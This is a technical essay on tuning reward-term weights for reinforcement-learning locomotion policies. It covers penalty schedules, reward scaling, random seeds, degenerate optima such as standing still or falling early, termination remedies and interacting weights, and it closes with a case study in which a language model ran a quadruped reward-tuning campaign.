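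r = (1 − w) × r_task + w × r_behavior

One set of policies trained on the full reward throughout. The other trained with w = 0 until the task reward stopped improving, after which w rose gradually to its target. On four simulated manipulation tasks with a target of 0.25, waiting to raise w increased the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, the average success rate over three targets rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. Waiting makes more weights usable, but with a target of 0.75, both sets still failed almost completely at manipulation.

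Introducing the behavior terms after 250,000 steps worked better than including them from the start. Waiting longer than that worked better still, but how much longer made little difference. Raising w over 200,000 steps instead of all at once also made little difference, although slower changes did slightly better.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) is more cautious because a sudden change in the reward changes the returns that the value function must learn to predict, and the policy may stay adapted to the earlier objective. The algorithms that Freitag and colleagues tested are partly protected from this because they store the two rewards separately and can recalculate the total for old data whenever w changes. PPO can't do this because it doesn't keep old data. Most settings had only three runs, and the tasks did not include a legged robot with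 a many-term reward like the Lite3's. Freitag and colleagues also cite Pathare and colleagues, who found rewards introduced in stages largely ineffective. The Freitag experiment is good evidence that early penalties can prevent a policy from learning a task, but weaker evidence about the best schedule for a quadruped.

Miller, who trains robot hands and arms, advises avoiding penalties where possible. In tasks where a hand bounced or rotated balls, Miller at first subtracted 10 from the reward whenever the hand dropped one, but later realized that this can impede learning. Ending the episode is enough, because the robot then loses whatever reward it could still have earned. This works only if the remaining reward would have been positive, which it may not be once penalties add up.

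Smoothness is harder to get without penalties. Miller has tried penalizing fast movement, limiting joint speeds in the simulator, and averaging each action with the previous one, all with mixed results. Engineers who train walking robots have little choice but to use penalties, since NVIDIA considers regularization critical for getting a policy onto hardware. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the penalties start small.

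### Borrowed rewards and minimal ones

Engineers also disagree about where the first set of terms should come from. Morgenstein reuses one favourite set everywhere. He found its weights by trial and error rather than from first principles, but the set already fixes many faults that a new project would otherwise have to discover. However, the weights suit the robots they were tuned on, which may be why the Solo12 would not walk with ANYmal's reward.

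Seo and colleagues, by contrast, use fewer than ten terms. They reward velocity tracking, foot height and staying upright long enough to continue the episode, and they penalize unusual joint poses, a leaning torso, crossed or non-parallel feet, and rapid changes of action. They argue that a long list slows tuning and often makes training brittle. Miller similarly argues that a manipulation result that needed fifteen task rewards is unlikely to be reproduced by others or to carry over to another task.

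Counting reward terms exaggerates the difference, because other parts of the set-up can have the same effect as a term. Seo and colleagues end the episode when anything but a foot touches the ground, whereas the Lite3's reward includes a collision penalty. They mirror the training data to encourage a symmetric gait, while the reward for the two-legged robot in *Design Notes* penalizes asymmetric knees. They also limit the actions to each joint's range.

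Their experiments compare learning algorithms, not rewards with many terms and rewards with few. Zhao and colleagues used 15 to 22 reward terms to train the same two humanoid models, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1, to walk, and also got them working on hardware. Fewer than ten terms can be enough for these robots, but nobody has shown that using twenty makes the result worse. The better argument for a short list is that it takes less effort to tune.

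Menlo's method for its Asimov robot falls between the two approaches. *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) says that Menlo drew heavily on rewards published by Unitree, Booster Robotics and the open-source project mjlab, and changed them where Asimov's body was different. The table lists all thirteen terms with the reasons given in that post and in Menlo's reward documentation.

| Reward term | Weight | Reason for keeping or changing it |
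|---|---|---|
| Linear-velocity tracking | 1.0, adjusted during training | Follow the commanded speed |
| Yaw-rate tracking | 0.5, adjusted during training | Follow the commanded turn |
| Trunk tilt | −5.0 | Stay upright |
| Upright posture | set by a schedule | Keep the torso stable |
| Joint pose | set by a schedule | Allow hips and knees a wide range, but keep the ankles within their limited travel |
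| Pelvis rotation | −0.08, raised from −0.05 | A stance only about 21 cm wide makes sideways balance harder |
| Angular momentum | −0.03 | Same reason |
| Contact force above about 350 N | −0.0005 | Stop the robot stamping and protect the hardware |
| Stumbling | −1.25 | Discourage foot contacts with a large sideways force |
| Foot air time | 0.5 | The legs are light enough for brief flight, and the term discourages shuffling |
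| Self-collision | −1.0 | Stop parts of the body hitting each other |
| Action rate | −1.0 | Smooth the commands |
| Torque | −0.0002 | Save effort |

Menlo left out the gait clock, a signal in Booster's set-up that indicates to the policy when each foot should swing. Menlo's robot, Asimov, has canted hips and knees that bend backwards, and Menlo wanted the policy to learn a gait that suited this body, even if training might need more data.

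Most of the changes follow from measurements of the robot, such as stance width and ankle range, which an engineer can make before watching any rollout. These measurements are good reasons to try a term, but Menlo doesn't compare the full reward with versions that leave out a term. Menlo also doesn't consider the reward the main reason that Asimov walks. Its *How we achieved zero-shot sim2real for Asimov* (2026) credits better motor models, more predictable hardware and cleaner communication with the motors. By then the training also included a style reward based on recorded motions.

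To test whether a reward term is necessary, an engineer has to train without it. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a robot that rolls a patient over, removing one term at a time and running each new policy 100 times on each of five body models. Without the force penalty, the policy used far more force but earned more raw reward, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have dropped the penalty. Without the smoothness penalty, the safety figures hardly changed, but the robot completed the task less often and its force could jump suddenly.

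### One weight at a time or several

If an engineer changes two weights at once and the gait improves, either change may have caused the improvement, or one may have helped while the other made the gait worse. Changing one weight at a time avoids this ambiguity but takes more runs. It works best when the terms control separate features of the movement, and Morgenstein tries to choose them that way. For example, a robot can walk at 1 m/s whether it lifts its feet 10 or 15 centimetres, so an engineer can adjust speed and foot height almost independently, even though they are physically connected.

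Other terms overlap so much that it makes sense to change them together. Menlo responded to Asimov's narrow stance by raising the penalties for pelvis rotation and angular momentum. *Design Notes* lists four terms that affect how the legs step: alternating hips, bent knees, time in the air and symmetric knees. Adjusting one may require changing another.

Zhao and colleagues' software can multiply a whole group of settings by a single factor, which keeps the ratios within the group and leaves only one number to search over. They describe this for motor gains, but it also works for reward settings. An engineer could double all the smoothness penalties in one run and see whether the jitter goes away before working out which penalty was responsible. When several weights could be causing a visible fault, this is probably quicker than changing each one separately. Separate runs are safer when two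 weights may work against each other.

### Why one good run is not enough

In all of these comparisons, the difference could have come from chance rather than the new weights. A random seed is the number that initializes a program's random choices, such as the network's starting parameters and the noise in its actions. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced coinciding learning curves, while five runs with the same reward but different seeds diverged substantially. Keeping the seed fixed while changing a weight doesn't solve the problem, because the new reward leads to different updates and the two runs soon diverge.

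The features engineers tune last may be the most affected by chance. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a simulated human body to sprint, using five random seeds. With all five, the body covered 98 to 101 metres in ten seconds and moved its legs similarly, but its arm movements varied. The paper suggests this may be because the upper body contributes less to the reward. If the same is true of robots, a single training run may be a fair guide to velocity tracking but a poor guide to a lightly weighted style term.

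Seeds can also affect results on hardware. In a peg-insertion task for a robot arm, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot. The researchers trained several seeds and kept the policy that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), one of three training methods gave inconsistent results across three seeds on a physical humanoid, while the paper's own method tracked the commanded speed with all three seeds.

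Suppose velocity error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.042 m/s even if changing the weights has no effect, so an apparent improvement of 0.02 m/s is weak evidence that the change helped. If the engineer averages five runs before the change and five after, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.019 m/s, and an improvement of 0.04 m/s is stronger evidence. An engineer who judges by single runs and keeps every change that looks better will accept about half of the changes that do nothing.

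NVIDIA, Zhao and colleagues, and Miller all recommend at least five seeds. Zhao and colleagues say that large differences between seeds often point to a fragile reward or training schedule rather than bad luck. Five seeds can still miss occasional failures, though. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran simple learning problems 250 times per setting and found that results were often skewed or fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. If one run in five fails, three seeds will all succeed 51% of the time, and five seeds 33% of the time.

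The guides differ on when to train with several seeds. NVIDIA's tips recommend five seeds for the final settings, while Miller recommends running several as early as possible. One seed is usually enough while the faults are obvious, such as a robot crawling on its shins. The extra runs become worthwhile once the engineer is choosing between two acceptable gaits.

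## How the weights interact

Even if every training run with the same weights gave the same policy, an engineer would struggle to predict what changing one weight would do. The effect depends on the size of the reward term's values, all the other weights, the discount factor and what happens when an episode ends. Fairly simple mathematics explains much of this. The worked examples below combine published weights with assumed torques, speeds and fall rates, so their results are illustrative and are not measurements from the projects named.

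### A weight and the size of its term

The Lite3 reward multiplies the sum of squared joint torques by −0.00001. If each of the twelve joints produces 20 newton-metres, the sum is 12 × 20² = 4,800 and the penalty is 0.048 per step, about a twentieth of what perfect velocity tracking earns. At 5 newton-metres per joint, the penalty is 0.003. The table applies six weights from Yang and colleagues' reward to one imagined step of brisk walking.

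| Reward term | Assumed movement | Value before weighting | Weight | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint acceleration | 200 rad/s² in each joint | 480,000 | −0.00000025 | −0.120 |
| Torque | 20 Nm in each joint | 4,800 | −0.00001 | −0.048 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.1 m/s | 0.01 | −2.0 | −0.020 |
| Action rate | change of 0.3 for each joint | 1.08 | −0.01 | −0.011 |
| Base orientation | tilt of 10° | 0.030 | −0.2 | −0.006 |
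| Base height | 3 cm too low | 0.0009 | −1.0 | −0.001 |

The smallest weight produces the largest penalty. The base-height weight looks strong, but even a ten-centimetre crouch would add a penalty of only 0.01, because the term squares a distance in metres. If the code measured height in centimetres, the same weight would give a penalty of 100.

An engineer therefore can't judge a weight by its size, or safely copy it from another robot. *Bridging the Gap* lists a squared-torque weight of −0.0002 for three small Unitree quadrupeds and −0.00000015 for the knees and ankles of the G1 humanoid, a factor of about 1,300. Larger torques could explain part of the difference. If a humanoid joint produced ten times the torque of a quadruped joint, its squared torque would be a hundred times larger, but its penalty would still be only about a thirteenth as large. Weights can also differ a lot between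 similar robots. The movement that gives the Lite3 a torque penalty of 0.048 would give a penalty of 0.96 with the weight for the Unitree quadrupeds, whose reward for perfect linear tracking is 1.5.

*Shape Your Body*, which trains many different robots with one reward, averages its joint terms over the joints and its foot terms over the feet, so a robot with 12 joints and one with 29 get the same torque value if every joint produces 20 newton-metres. Averaging doesn't correct for the higher torque that a heavier robot needs in each joint.

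Engineers can also use the ratio between weights to decide which requirement the policy gives up first. In *Visual CPG-RL*, Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert (2022) trained a quadruped to follow velocity commands among obstacles, where it can't always follow them. They gave forward speed a weight of 3, sideways speed 0.75 and turning rate 0.5, all with the usual exponential and σ at 0.25. Moving 0.5 m/s slower than commanded lowers the reward by 3 × 0.63 = 1.9, while turning at 0.5 rad/s without a command to turn lowers it by 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.32. They chose the high forward weight so that the robot would, for example, turn when it approached an obstacle head-on.

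### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still alter training through the value network. If the network's relative error stays the same, its absolute errors are multiplied by c and its squared error by c². Making the weights 100 times as large therefore makes the value loss 10,000 times as large. *POISE* (2026) derives this relation for learners that store past experience, but notes that it applies only to the loss, so training may not follow the same course at a different scale.

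Experiments show that reward scale can matter a great deal, though not always. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found large effects that were inconsistent across tasks and scaling factors. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a small learner got much worse when rewards were far above or below 1. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) multiplied the rewards of three simulated bodies by one constant and more than doubled PPO's average reward. The paper hypothesizes that this brings rewards closer to an untrained value network's outputs.

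*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) offers more direct evidence about the cause. It varied how many times a simple learner updated its value network in each round. Rescaling the rewards helped with 1 or 10 updates but made no significant difference with 100. The benefit seems to come mainly from making the value network easier to train, so it disappears when the network gets enough updates.

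That supports NVIDIA's practice of scaling down all the weights when the value loss is high. Zhao and colleagues automate this rescaling by dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread. When they multiplied all the rewards for G1 velocity tracking by 100, this normalization recovered nearly the original performance. At the original scale, it gave only a modest improvement.

Halving every weight cuts the value loss to a quarter even if the predictions are no better in relative terms, so a lower loss after rescaling does not by itself show progress. Many learners also add a bonus for random actions, separate from the reward, to encourage exploration. Doubling the reward weights halves the bonus's relative influence, so the engineer has to double the bonus as well to keep the balance unchanged.

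### What a higher weight guarantees

Changing one weight does have one predictable effect if training always finds the best policy. Let J(π) be the list of discounted totals that policy π achieves on each term, averaged over many rollouts and before weighting. The return is then w·J(π), meaning each total times its weight, added up. Suppose π is the best policy for weights w, and π′ is the best for weights w′. Each policy must do at least as well as the other under its own weights:

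w·J(π) ≥ w·J(π′)

w′·J(π′) ≥ w′·J(π)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(w′ − w)·(J(π′) − J(π)) ≥ 0

If the engineer changes only weight k, all the other differences in weight are zero, which leaves

(w′ₖ − wₖ) × (Jₖ(π′) − Jₖ(π)) ≥ 0

Raising a weight therefore can't lower the total of its own term. Strengthening a penalty means making its weight more negative, which can't increase the total of the penalized term. For example, moving the action-rate weight from −0.01 to −0.02 can't increase the total squared change in action.

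The result doesn't restrict the other terms. Suppose a robot has only two possible gaits, neither of which leads to falls, with the average values per step shown below. Tracking has weight 1 and foot height has weight 0.5.

| Gait | Tracking | Roughness | Foot height | Total with roughness at −0.01 | Total with roughness at −0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.90 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
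| Shuffle | 0.85 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A stronger roughness penalty makes the shuffle the better gait. Roughness falls from 20 to 5, as guaranteed, but the robot also stops lifting its feet. The best gait stays the same until the weight reaches about −0.027, then switches completely. An engineer who doubles the weight and sees no effect may conclude that the weight hardly matters, then double it again and end up with the shuffle. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon et al., 2023) cites a similar warning about weighted sums in general, that small changes in the weights can greatly change the solution.

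The guarantee also applies only to the reward term, not to the fault the engineer wants to fix. If a higher weight on foot air time makes a robot with short steps stop stepping, the term's total rises from a negative value to zero, which satisfies the guarantee.

Even the tracking term can increase while the average velocity error grows. A robot with a constant velocity error of 0.45 m/s earns exp(−0.45²/0.25) = 0.44 per step. A robot that tracks perfectly half the time and is off by 1 m/s the other half earns an average of 0.51, although its average error is 0.50 m/s. The exponential is already close to zero at large errors, so increasing the error further barely lowers the reward. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, likewise note that such rewards tolerate temporary deviations better than squared costs do.

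Real learners can break the guarantee itself, because they improve a policy in small steps and may stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the return worse although a much better policy exists. Suppose the two trained policies fall short of the best possible returns by ε and ε′. The same addition then gives only

(w′ − w)·(J(π′) − J(π)) ≥ −(ε + ε′)

If each policy falls 2 short of the optimal return and the engineer raises one weight by 0.1, the total of that term can drop by as much as 4/0.1 = 40. With γ at 0.99, a term worth at most 1 per step can total at most 100. If the engineer raises the weight by 1 instead, the drop can't exceed 4. Small adjustments are therefore the least certain to move a term in the intended direction. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* describes a campaign in which higher tracking weights worsened velocity error. Imperfect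 training and the shape of the exponential could each explain that result.

Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted the cost for a problem simple enough that the local optimum is visible. Their controller had to balance a pendulum, and its only parameter set how much torque it applied for a given angle. The cost at each step was the squared angle plus w times the squared torque. The best setting was about −0.1, but there was a second low point near 0, where the pendulum hung straight down and the controller applied almost no torque. Increasing w made the difference in cost between these two settings smaller relative to the costs around them, so a search was more likely to end up at the one near 0. They liken this to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground because the penalty on effort is too high.

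### When standing still pays

A robot that stands still when told to walk collects some tracking reward anyway, and the amount depends strongly on the commanded speed. Its velocity error e equals the commanded speed v, so with the usual term exp(−e²/0.25) and a weight of 1, it receives exp(−v²/0.25).

| Commanded speed | Reward for standing still | Extra reward for perfect tracking |
|---|---|---|
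| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.018 | 0.98 |

At a command of 0.3 m/s, walking earns more reward than standing still only if it adds less than 0.30 per step in penalties. The imagined step of brisk walking above had penalties of about 0.21 in total. If walking had the same penalties at any speed, standing still would earn more for every command below about 0.24 m/s. In that case more training won't help, because the robot is already doing what earns the most reward.

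Standing still is a bad policy when the command is 1 m/s, but a learner can get stuck there. Speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s raises the tracking reward by only about 0.02, from 0.018 to 0.039, and a robot's first clumsy movements can easily incur penalties ten times that large. The big gains in tracking reward come later, when the robot is already moving at a good speed.

Smaller penalties or a larger tracking weight can help in both situations, but changing σ helps in one and makes the other worse. If the engineer widens σ from 0.25 to 1, the first 0.1 m/s towards a command of 1 m/s earns 0.08 instead of 0.02. At a command of 0.3 m/s, however, the advantage of walking shrinks from 0.30 to 0.09.

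Another option is to start with easier commands. Morgenstein describes a project that trained Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot to run at more than 5 m/s. The team first commanded speeds of up to 1 m/s and raised the limit as the policy improved. If the robot had been commanded to run at 5 m/s from the start, it would have earned exp(−100) for standing still, which is effectively zero, and its reward would still have been effectively zero once it learned to crawl forward.

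The formula for the error also matters. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the size of the velocity error rather than its square, with a weight of 2. At a command of 0.1 m/s, walking perfectly then earns 0.19 more than standing, compared with 0.08 for the usual squared form at the same weight. But the reward has a sharp peak at zero error. Morgenstein warns that a policy may jitter around such a peak and never settle, so he uses this form only for secondary terms such as trunk height.

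In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), the robot remained timid on difficult terrain and never got across with the exponential tracking reward alone. A common remedy is a reward for approaching a goal, but this robot could not measure its position. The paper instead added a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the commanded speed.

Discounting can produce a delayed version of the same fault. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot had to reach a target by the end of an episode. It received the task reward only at the end but penalties throughout, and walking incurred larger penalties than standing. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Suppose reaching the target takes 100 steps of walking, each with an extra penalty of 0.1, and γ is 0.99. If the robot leaves at once, the discounted extra penalties total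 6.3. If it leaves 400 steps later, they total 0.11, and the task reward is the same.

A motionless robot can look successful in the log because it rarely falls. One type of policy in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* had a high survival rate for this reason. The problem is visible in the velocity error and the video.

### When falling early pays

Standing still limits the penalties, but falling can end them altogether. Suppose that early in training a robot's penalties exceed its positive rewards by 0.1 per step. With γ at 0.99, carrying on indefinitely is worth

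−0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10

If the robot falls and the episode ends, its remaining reward is 0. Falling therefore gives a higher return unless the penalty for it exceeds 10. With the discount factor of 0.9988 that Hwangbo and colleagues used for walking, the threshold would be about 83, because penalties far in the future are discounted less.

Hämäläinen and colleagues found the same effect with their pendulum. Ending each run as soon as the pendulum tipped too far created a new local optimum, in which the controller pushed the pendulum over the limit to avoid further penalties. They warn that ending runs early, which usually speeds up training, can do harm when a reward's positive and negative terms are poorly balanced.

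The table compares the main remedies for the robot that loses 0.1 per step. In the last row, "value-neutral" means the learner treats a fall as if the episode had continued and then subtracts a fixed amount.

| Remedy | Value of carrying on | Value of falling now |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 |
| Termination penalty of 15 | −10 | −15 |
| Alive bonus of 0.2 per step | +10 | 0 |
| Negative rewards set to zero | 0 | 0 |
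| Negative rewards set to zero, then alive bonus of 0.2 | +20 | 0 |
| Value-neutral termination with an offset of 5 | −10 | −15 |

The termination penalty is the most direct remedy, but it has to be the right size. The miniature humanoid has a termination weight of −10, while *Bridging the Gap* gives the G1 −200. With γ at 0.99, these would deter falling as long as the other terms sum to more than −0.1 and −2 per step, respectively. Multiplying all weights by the length of a control step doesn't change these limits, because it scales the penalty and the other terms equally. Zhao and colleagues point out that the penalty has to be worse than the expected return from every state in which an episode can end. Those returns change during training, so a penalty that works at first may fail later.

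An alive bonus is a fixed reward for every step before a fall. Morgenstein prefers it to a termination penalty, which he finds harder to reason about and tune. He advises keeping the total reward positive from the start, so that the robot always loses reward when an episode ends.

For the best policy, though, the two remedies are equivalent if episodes have no time limit. A robot that falls after T steps collects a bonus b on each of them, which adds up to

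b × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × b/(1 − γ)

An alive bonus of b per step until termination at step T adds b/(1 − γ) − γ^T · b/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is what a termination penalty of b/(1 − γ) would subtract at step T. With γ at 0.99, an alive bonus of 0.2 and a termination penalty of 20 therefore rank all policies in the same order. Any advantage of the bonus must come from easier tuning or learning.

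Either remedy can also be too strong. Suppose a slow command earns a robot 0.7 per step for standing and 0.9 for walking, after penalties, but walking leads to a fall once in 500 steps on average. With γ at 0.99, the expected discounted return is 70 for standing and about 75 for walking. An alive bonus of 1 raises the return for standing to 170 but for walking only to about 159, because a fall now loses more future reward. Any bonus above about 0.31 makes standing the better choice, so an engineer who adds one to prevent early falls may get a robot that won't walk.

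*Shape Your Body* sets negative totals to zero and then adds an alive reward, so the reward is never negative at any step. But totals of −0.1 and −5 then produce the same reward, so the learner gets no extra reward for making a very bad movement slightly less bad.

Engineers can also avoid negative terms entirely by rewarding low effort instead of penalizing high effort. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest combining early termination with positive rewards as a good default because this leaves no bonus or penalty to tune, although the positive form slowed the search in their pendulum test. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) also makes every term non-negative, so that the robot cannot reduce a penalty by breaking a safety limit. It enforces these limits as constraints, and breaking one multiplies the rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is a probability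 of termination. If δ is 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 would shrink to 0.1, so breaking a limit would reduce the penalty for wasteful movement.

Value-neutral termination avoids having to guess how bad the future would have been. When an episode ends, Zhao and colleagues add the value network's own prediction to the final reward:

r_T + γV(x_T) − σ

Here x_T is the final state, and σ is a fixed offset, unrelated to the σ in the tracking term. A fall subtracts σ from the predicted value, reaching a goal adds it, and a time limit leaves the prediction unchanged. In the example, the prediction is −10 and σ is 5, so a fall is worth −15, which is worse than carrying on. If training raises the value of carrying on to 50, a fall is worth about 45, which is still 5 less.

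They tested this on the Booster T1 humanoid as it learned to stand up, with five seeds for each method. Fewer episodes ended badly than with a hand-tuned termination penalty, and results varied much less between seeds. They could use σ = 5 for all their tasks because they applied it after normalizing the rewards, so its relative size didn't depend on the weights. Rudin and colleagues had earlier used the value prediction only when episodes hit the time limit, which lowered the value loss and raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

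Value-neutral termination is vulnerable to errors in the value network's predictions. If the network overestimates the value of a fallen state, the learner adds that error to the final reward and then trains the network on the result. Zhao and colleagues recommend reducing σ, or fixing the reward first, if the value loss rises after an engineer switches to this method. The comparison covers only one task, so it doesn't establish that value-neutral termination always beats a well-tuned penalty.

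Zhao and colleagues describe another remedy that does not change the reward. They hold the simulated robot up with artificial forces, like a harness, and remove the support over the first 2,000 rounds. In a test with the G1, again with five seeds, this shortened the initial period of negative rewards and led to a higher final reward.

### How changing one weight at a time can stall

Changing one weight at a time can miss improvements that need two changes together. Suppose a and b are the strengths of a foot-height term and a smoothness penalty, in arbitrary units. If the first is too strong for the second, the robot stamps, and if the second is too strong for the first, it shuffles. If both are too weak, the gait is sloppy. Let the designer's score for the trained policy be

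F = −10(a − b)² − (a + b − 4)²

The best possible score is 0, at a = b = 2. The engineer starts at a = b = 1, where F = −4.

| a | b | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −4.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −4.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Raising both weights together removes three quarters of the shortfall, but raising either one alone by half makes the gait worse, and lowering either by the same amount is worse still, at −8.75. An engineer who tries only these four single-weight changes would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the starting weights are the best available.

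With smaller steps, the engineer would see some progress. With b fixed at 1, any increase in a of less than about 0.36 improves the score, and the best choice, a = 1.18, gives −3.64. The engineer could then adjust b, then a again, and so on. Each perfect adjustment removes only 18% of the remaining distance to 2, so getting within 0.1 would take twelve adjustments, each requiring several training runs. The first improvement is also so small that differences between seeds could hide it.

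The weights are hard to tune because the best value of each depends on the other. Hämäläinen and colleagues describe this kind of dependence using the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how a score curves. Large entries off the diagonal mean that changing one variable requires changing another to stay at the best available score. For F, the entry for each weight alone is −22 and the entry for the pair is 18. If the weights were independent, the entry for the pair would be 0, and tuning each weight once would be enough.

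### Terms that act as independent knobs

One way to remove the link is to tune different quantities. If the engineer works with the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, the same score becomes

F = −10d² − (s − 4)²

The best sum is now 4 and the best difference is 0, and changing either one doesn't change the best value of the other. In practice, this means adjusting the overall strength of a group of terms separately from the balance within it, as the group factor in Zhao and colleagues' software allows.

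Engineers can also choose terms that interfere less with each other, the "independent knobs" that Morgenstein looks for. Terms with a target value seem best suited to this. A term with a target foot height of 10 centimetres stops favoring a change in height once the foot reaches the target, while a torque penalty keeps favoring less movement at any speed.

Merging overlapping terms leaves fewer weights to tune. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) penalized the power lost in the motors and found this single weight easier to tune than separate weights for torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration. They calculated the loss from measured friction and motor constants. For a joint that produces 2 newton-metres while turning at 5 radians per second, their formula gives about 0.87 watts lost to heating and 0.24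 watts to friction. The constants set the relative penalties on torque and speed, so the engineer only has to choose how heavily to weight power loss against tracking.

Bellegarda and colleagues moved some requirements, including trunk height and foot clearance, out of the reward. Their policy adjusts a set of oscillators that generate the foot movements, and trunk height and foot clearance are settings of that generator. The reward needs just six terms, all about the trunk's motion and power use. The program varies these two settings during training, so the policy learns to walk with many combinations. An operator can then change the step height on the finished robot without retraining it, which isn't possible with a reward weight. However, the feet can only follow the kind of path the generator can produce.

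An engineer can check whether the weights interact by changing one and comparing the unweighted value of every reward term before and after, over several seeds. If a higher smoothness penalty also lowers the feet, the engineer should adjust the smoothness and foot-height weights together. The result holds only near the weights tested, because the gait can switch abruptly further away, as the trot did in the example above.

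## What a tuning campaign takes: runs, time and know-how

Testing a change to one weight takes ten training runs if every reward term is compared before and after the change, with five seeds each time. Engineers rarely publish how many runs they did or why. One of the few detailed records comes from a project in which a language model did most of the tuning.

### Fourteen waves of experiments

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta describe more than 70 experiments on DHAV1, a simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints that had to follow velocity commands over rough ground. A person set the direction by giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, short instructions, such as to consult published code for rough terrain. Claude did most of the work. Using logged numbers and error messages, it edited the reward and the terrain, started runs on four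 graphics cards, stopped the bad ones and chose the next changes. The paper doesn't describe anyone judging the gait on video.

The runs came in fourteen batches, or waves. In the first, the total reward stayed at about 7 to 10 because penalties on posture and effort cancelled much of what the robot earned for tracking. The agent reduced the penalties, for example changing the trunk tilt weight from −5 to −1, and the robot explored more. But many runs froze partway through when the physics engine locked up. Up to Wave 5, the agent looked for the cause in settings such as the difficulty schedule, the starting positions and the number of simulated robots. Simulating fewer robots delayed the freezes but didn't prevent them.

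In Wave 6 the agent compared types of terrain. Runs on mixtures with boxes and stair-like shapes froze repeatedly, while runs on bumps and slopes finished, so it switched to the smoother mixture. Before that, freezes had made it hard to tell whether a change in the reward had helped. Terrain didn't explain every unfinished run, though, since in later waves often only 30% to 50% of runs finished. Wave 11, with just four runs, was the first in which all of them finished. The smoother ground was probably also easier to walk on, so the higher rewards that followed can't be attributed entirely to better weights.

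In Wave 7 the agent copied four reward terms from published code for other quadrupeds, covering diagonal stepping, differences in air time between steps, symmetry between the legs, and foot contact when the robot has no command to move. The agent also tried weights of −10 on trunk height and tilt and −0.1 on contact force. The result was what the paper calls a dead policy, in which every episode ended when the trunk hit the ground. More moderate penalties got the robot walking, and stronger gait and tracking terms improved it further. From Wave 9 on, the agent mostly changed one weight at a time and then combined the changes that seemed to help.

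| Wave | Run | Main change | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | exp033 | Harsh penalties | −0.85 | not given |
| 7 or 8 | exp035 | Moderate penalties | 65.6 | not given |
| 8 | exp039 | Stronger gait term, tracking weights 5 and 2.5 | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 9 | exp043 | Tracking weights 7 and 3.5, gait weight 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | exp052 | Gait weight 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
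| 10 | exp053 | Height weight −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| 11 | exp058 | Gait weight 0.5, height and tilt weights −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 12 | exp063 | Weight on air-time variance from −4 to −6 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 13 | exp066 | Tracking weights 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| 14 | exp071 | Gait weight 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |
| 14 | exp072 | Repeat of exp063 | 153.4 | 0.263 |

The agent tried seven gait weights between 0 and 2.5 and got the lowest velocity error at 0.5. Khandelwal and Gupta suggest that a weaker gait term leaves the policy freer to reduce its tracking error.

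Raising the tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 gave the highest total reward in the table but a larger velocity error than any other late run. Most of the increase in reward comes from the larger weights themselves. Multiplying both by 8/7 adds 14% to tracking's contribution even if the robot moves exactly as before, and the total rose by 13.5%. Khandelwal and Gupta recognize this and compare runs by velocity error instead. Elsewhere they argue that the reward matched the goal because error fell as reward rose. That pattern fits the large early improvements better than the late runs.

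### How much the final numbers prove

Velocity error fell about 9%, from 0.29 in Wave 8 to 0.263 in Wave 12. Most of the improvement came when the agent raised the tracking weights to 7 and 3.5, and the error fell to 0.27. But the 0.29 comes from a run logged at 991 rounds and the 0.27 from a run of 2,000, so longer training may explain the difference. Elsewhere, the paper reports an error of about 0.32 with these stronger weights, which is worse than before the change. If both 0.27 and 0.32 are right, other settings or chance changed the error by 0.05, almost twice the improvement from Wave 8 to Wave 12.

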